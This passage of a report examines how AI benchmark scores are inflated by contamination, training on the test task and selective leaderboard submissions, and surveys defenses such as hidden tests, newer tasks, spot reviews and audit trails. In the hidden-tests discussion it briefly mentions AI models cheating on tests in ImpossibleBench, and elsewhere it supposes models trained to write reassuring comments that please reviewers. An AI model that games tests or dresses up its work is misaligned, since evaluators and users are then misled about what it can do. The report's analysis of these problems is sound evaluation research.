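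Difficulty is the more likely explanation, because small choices about which pictures to include had large effects. Recht and colleagues also built another set from the same pool of correctly labeled photographs, using those that the most workers had recognized. Compared with the original ImageNet set, models scored about 2 points higher on this set and about 12 points lower on the one meant to match the original. However, this comparison of models cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

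Blum and Hardt suggest one reason the effect is small. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the last one is unintentionally following something like the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that researchers usually train all their models on the same fixed set of images, which limits the models they can submit. This second reason doesn't apply to language models, whose developers choose their own training data.

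### Training for the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that training on the test task distorts comparisons between models, though they do not consider it misconduct. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a benchmark requires to train a model, without training on its questions. For example, a developer might add other multiple-choice questions to the training text, or choose the mixture of training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

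Researchers tested 56 models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. At equal training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

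A second experiment makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The questions were the same in both versions, so the lead depended on the format, which this report calls reliance.

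Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in reasoning models. Their method, which needs no separate practice set, first trains a model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In published scores, fine-tuned versions of one mathematics model averaged 27 points above the original. The gap nearly disappeared after every version went through this procedure, although models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

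Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their procedure trains the original model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have taught that model some of what the fine-tuned versions had learned. The procedure worked about equally well on held-out questions, which rules out simple memorization but not this kind of learning.

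Neither study tested software engineering. Practice on tasks like the benchmark's also benefits people who use the model for just those tasks, but the resulting score is misleading when people read it as evidence of a broader ability.

### Publishing only the best version

Fresh questions do not prevent every kind of tuning to a benchmark. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where users write their own prompts, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so new questions arrive every day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

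If 27 versions are equally good and their measured ratings vary independently, the highest rating will on average be 2 standard errors too high. Fresh votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but only if they replace the votes the company used to choose the version. Some of the gain from testing many versions may be real, since one version may be better than the rest.

Access to data was also unequal. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the comparisons, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of this data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. New prompts on a live leaderboard resemble earlier ones enough that training on the earlier ones helps.

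Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after one of its models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. According to LayerLens' *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage*, LMArena replied that every developer is equally free to submit several versions. Even if that is true, a company that submits 27 versions gets a larger advantage than one that can afford to train only one.

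Companies can also choose which benchmarks to highlight. Baack (2026) argues that they now use the benchmarks highlighted in model releases less as standard measurements than as flexible material for a story of progress.

### What each defense addresses

| Defense | Main fault it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Memorized answers and special cases | Practice on similar tasks |
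| Tasks newer than the model | Contamination | Practice on similar tasks |
| Altered protocol | Reliance on wording, format or order | Habits that the alteration does not disturb |
| Unannounced human review | Neglected quality and weak tests | Small differences between models |
| Suite of unlike tasks | Narrow specialization | Qualities that none of the tasks scores |

**Hidden tests.** If nobody outside the benchmark can read the tests for `unique`, a developer can't write the hard-coded version, which returns stored answers to three known lists. Kaggle computes the final ranking on a second hidden set, so the voting attack wouldn't improve a developer's final rank. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero. But the tangled `unique` still passes any hidden test that checks only its answers on short lists, because hiding a test doesn't change what it measures.

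Hidden tasks can also leak during use. When an evaluator tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the prompts. Singh and colleagues count access to such prompts among the data advantages of companies that serve their own models.

**Newer tasks.** *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains 612 dated problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. Evaluators can therefore limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends or, if the developer hasn't disclosed that date, after its release. The scores of a DeepSeek coding model released in September 2023 dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o's scores dropped around its cutoff date in November 2023. The different timing strengthens the evidence of contamination, because a run of harder contests would have affected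 both models at once. However, each two-month period had only about 40 LeetCode problems, so any one score had a standard error of up to 8 points.

In the same comparison, some models did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench, and most of these were fine-tuned versions of openly available models. SWE-rebench applies the same dating principle to tasks from GitHub projects.

Efficiency is one quality that LiveCodeBench measures and HumanEval mostly misses. LiveCodeBench's tests include large inputs meant to make slow algorithms fail, and these inputs, rather than the problems' release dates, would probably catch the tangled `unique`.

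Without dates, evaluators have to look for overlap between the training data and the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, carefully compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. Outsiders can't run this check on most commercial models, so Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should report the overlap themselves.

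Even a full report would leave the line between contamination and training on the test task unclear. *Soft Contamination* examines training examples that restate a test item in different words, which searches for matching text miss. It treats these examples as a source of shallow generalization, in which a model also improves on other test items that have no such duplicate. Newer test items would not remove that advantage.

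*Bad Genius* and the ARC and HellaSwag experiment change a test's format while keeping the task the same. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) used a similar method outside programming, running classic psychology experiments on language models. One Llama model showed a 46% conformity effect, which looked like a replication of the human result, but the effect fell to 4% when the researchers replaced the surface content. The model had probably recognized a famous experiment. Another effect grew after the same kind of change, so altering a test can move results in either direction.

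Designers of coding benchmarks could rename functions, reword issues or reorder tool output. If they announce these changes in advance, developers can train on them too.

A human reviewer could catch tangled programs that pass the tests, but reading every program is too expensive. Organizers can instead spot-check a random sample of the passing programs after developers submit them. The organizers can publish the review criteria in advance and keep only the choice of programs secret, so that developers know the standard but can't prepare particular answers.

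A small sample can reveal common faults but is too imprecise to rank models well. If 5% of a model's passing patches share a serious fault, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. But if reviewers reject 30% of those 50, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. It would take roughly 290 reviews of each model to reliably distinguish a 30% rejection rate from a 20% one.

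METR's study with project maintainers comes closest to such a check, because the maintainers reviewed patches after the developers had released the models. Reviewers also rejected some human patches, so organizers should mix those in. There is little evidence yet on whether regular spot checks would lead developers to train for better code. They might instead train models to please reviewers, for example by writing reassuring comments.

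Shibaev and colleagues found that gains on SWE-bench often failed to carry over to other tasks. They recommended broad assessment for the leading models, suites of different tasks for research on smaller models, and studies with people for narrow applications. They also point out that the launch post for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder gave results on eight coding-related tasks, five of which resembled SWE-bench. A model specialized in fixing GitHub issues would look broadly capable on that list, so reporting many benchmarks is not enough.

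A varied suite makes it harder to raise the whole score with one narrow trick, but it doesn't help with readability if every task is scored only on passing tests.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Hiding a benchmark's tasks makes it harder for developers to tune their methods to them, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. OpenAI's audits found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, whose tests are public. With a private benchmark such as FrontierCode, outsiders have to rely on the owner to check its tasks for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluation, covering both Chatbot Arena and benchmarks that companies assemble themselves.

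Ganhotra, in his November 2026 article, proposes a single rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and report:

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require, such as the name of a function;
- what the organizers did to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

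He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not say what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. The code editor company Cursor promoted a model with results on its own CursorBench, and nobody outside the two companies can check either company's figures.

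The proposal adds little work to a proper review of a public benchmark, but some of its disclosures conflict with the secrecy of a private one. For example, if a test requires a function called `get_annotation`, an audit trail that lists this requirement also reveals to developers how to pass. Putting the name in the task description is better because it fixes the fault and makes the disclosure unnecessary.

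Labels for individual tasks are easier to reconcile with secrecy. An owner could number the tasks and publish the numbers of those that reviewers considered faulty and those that each model solved. Outsiders could then recalculate every score without the faulty tasks, although they would have to trust the owner's reviewers or an independent group with access to the tasks. The owner could also publish retired tasks in full so that outsiders could judge their quality, which is some evidence about the quality of the current ones.

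An audit trail would not have exposed Meta's 27 versions unless it also covered submissions. Ganhotra's list mostly concerns the benchmark, while Singh and colleagues' proposals concern the people who use it. A leaderboard probably needs both, because even with flawless tasks, scores can be inflated if companies are allowed to withdraw bad results.

### Costs and upkeep

Most coding benchmarks fall well short of these standards. *Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 572 of them from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 82.5% did nothing about contamination, and 48.1% had no quality check, such as a manual review or a test run of the code. In 64%, the evaluation ran only once, so readers couldn't tell how much the scores varied by chance. More than twice as many new benchmarks included human checks in 2025 as in 2024, but the total number of flawed benchmarks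 kept growing because so many more appeared.

Cao and colleagues also questioned 49 people and found that ignorance is part of the problem. More than 40% did not know that the experimental setup could affect whether others can reproduce a result. Two participants objected that time, money and staff are limited.

Some defenses take much more work than others. LiveCodeBench takes fairly little work to keep fresh because it automatically collects problems that other organizations have already written and tested for their contests. Careful repository tasks take far more work, and maintainers spent over 6,000 hours in all on FrontierCode's. If the tasks leak or models begin to solve nearly all of them, someone has to repeat much of that work, and scores on the new tasks are not directly comparable with the old ones.

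Companies that sell models or coding tools can afford this work, but they have a stake in the results. Academic groups have less of a stake but often move on after publishing. Shibaev and colleagues call for sustained maintenance instead of one-off releases. Chandra, in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, suggests that a community could bear the costs of better benchmarks more easily than a single organization.

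But shared ownership does not guarantee independence. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project that relied on volunteers' votes. Singh and colleagues think some of its problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies, while its organizers struggled to keep up with requests to add new models.
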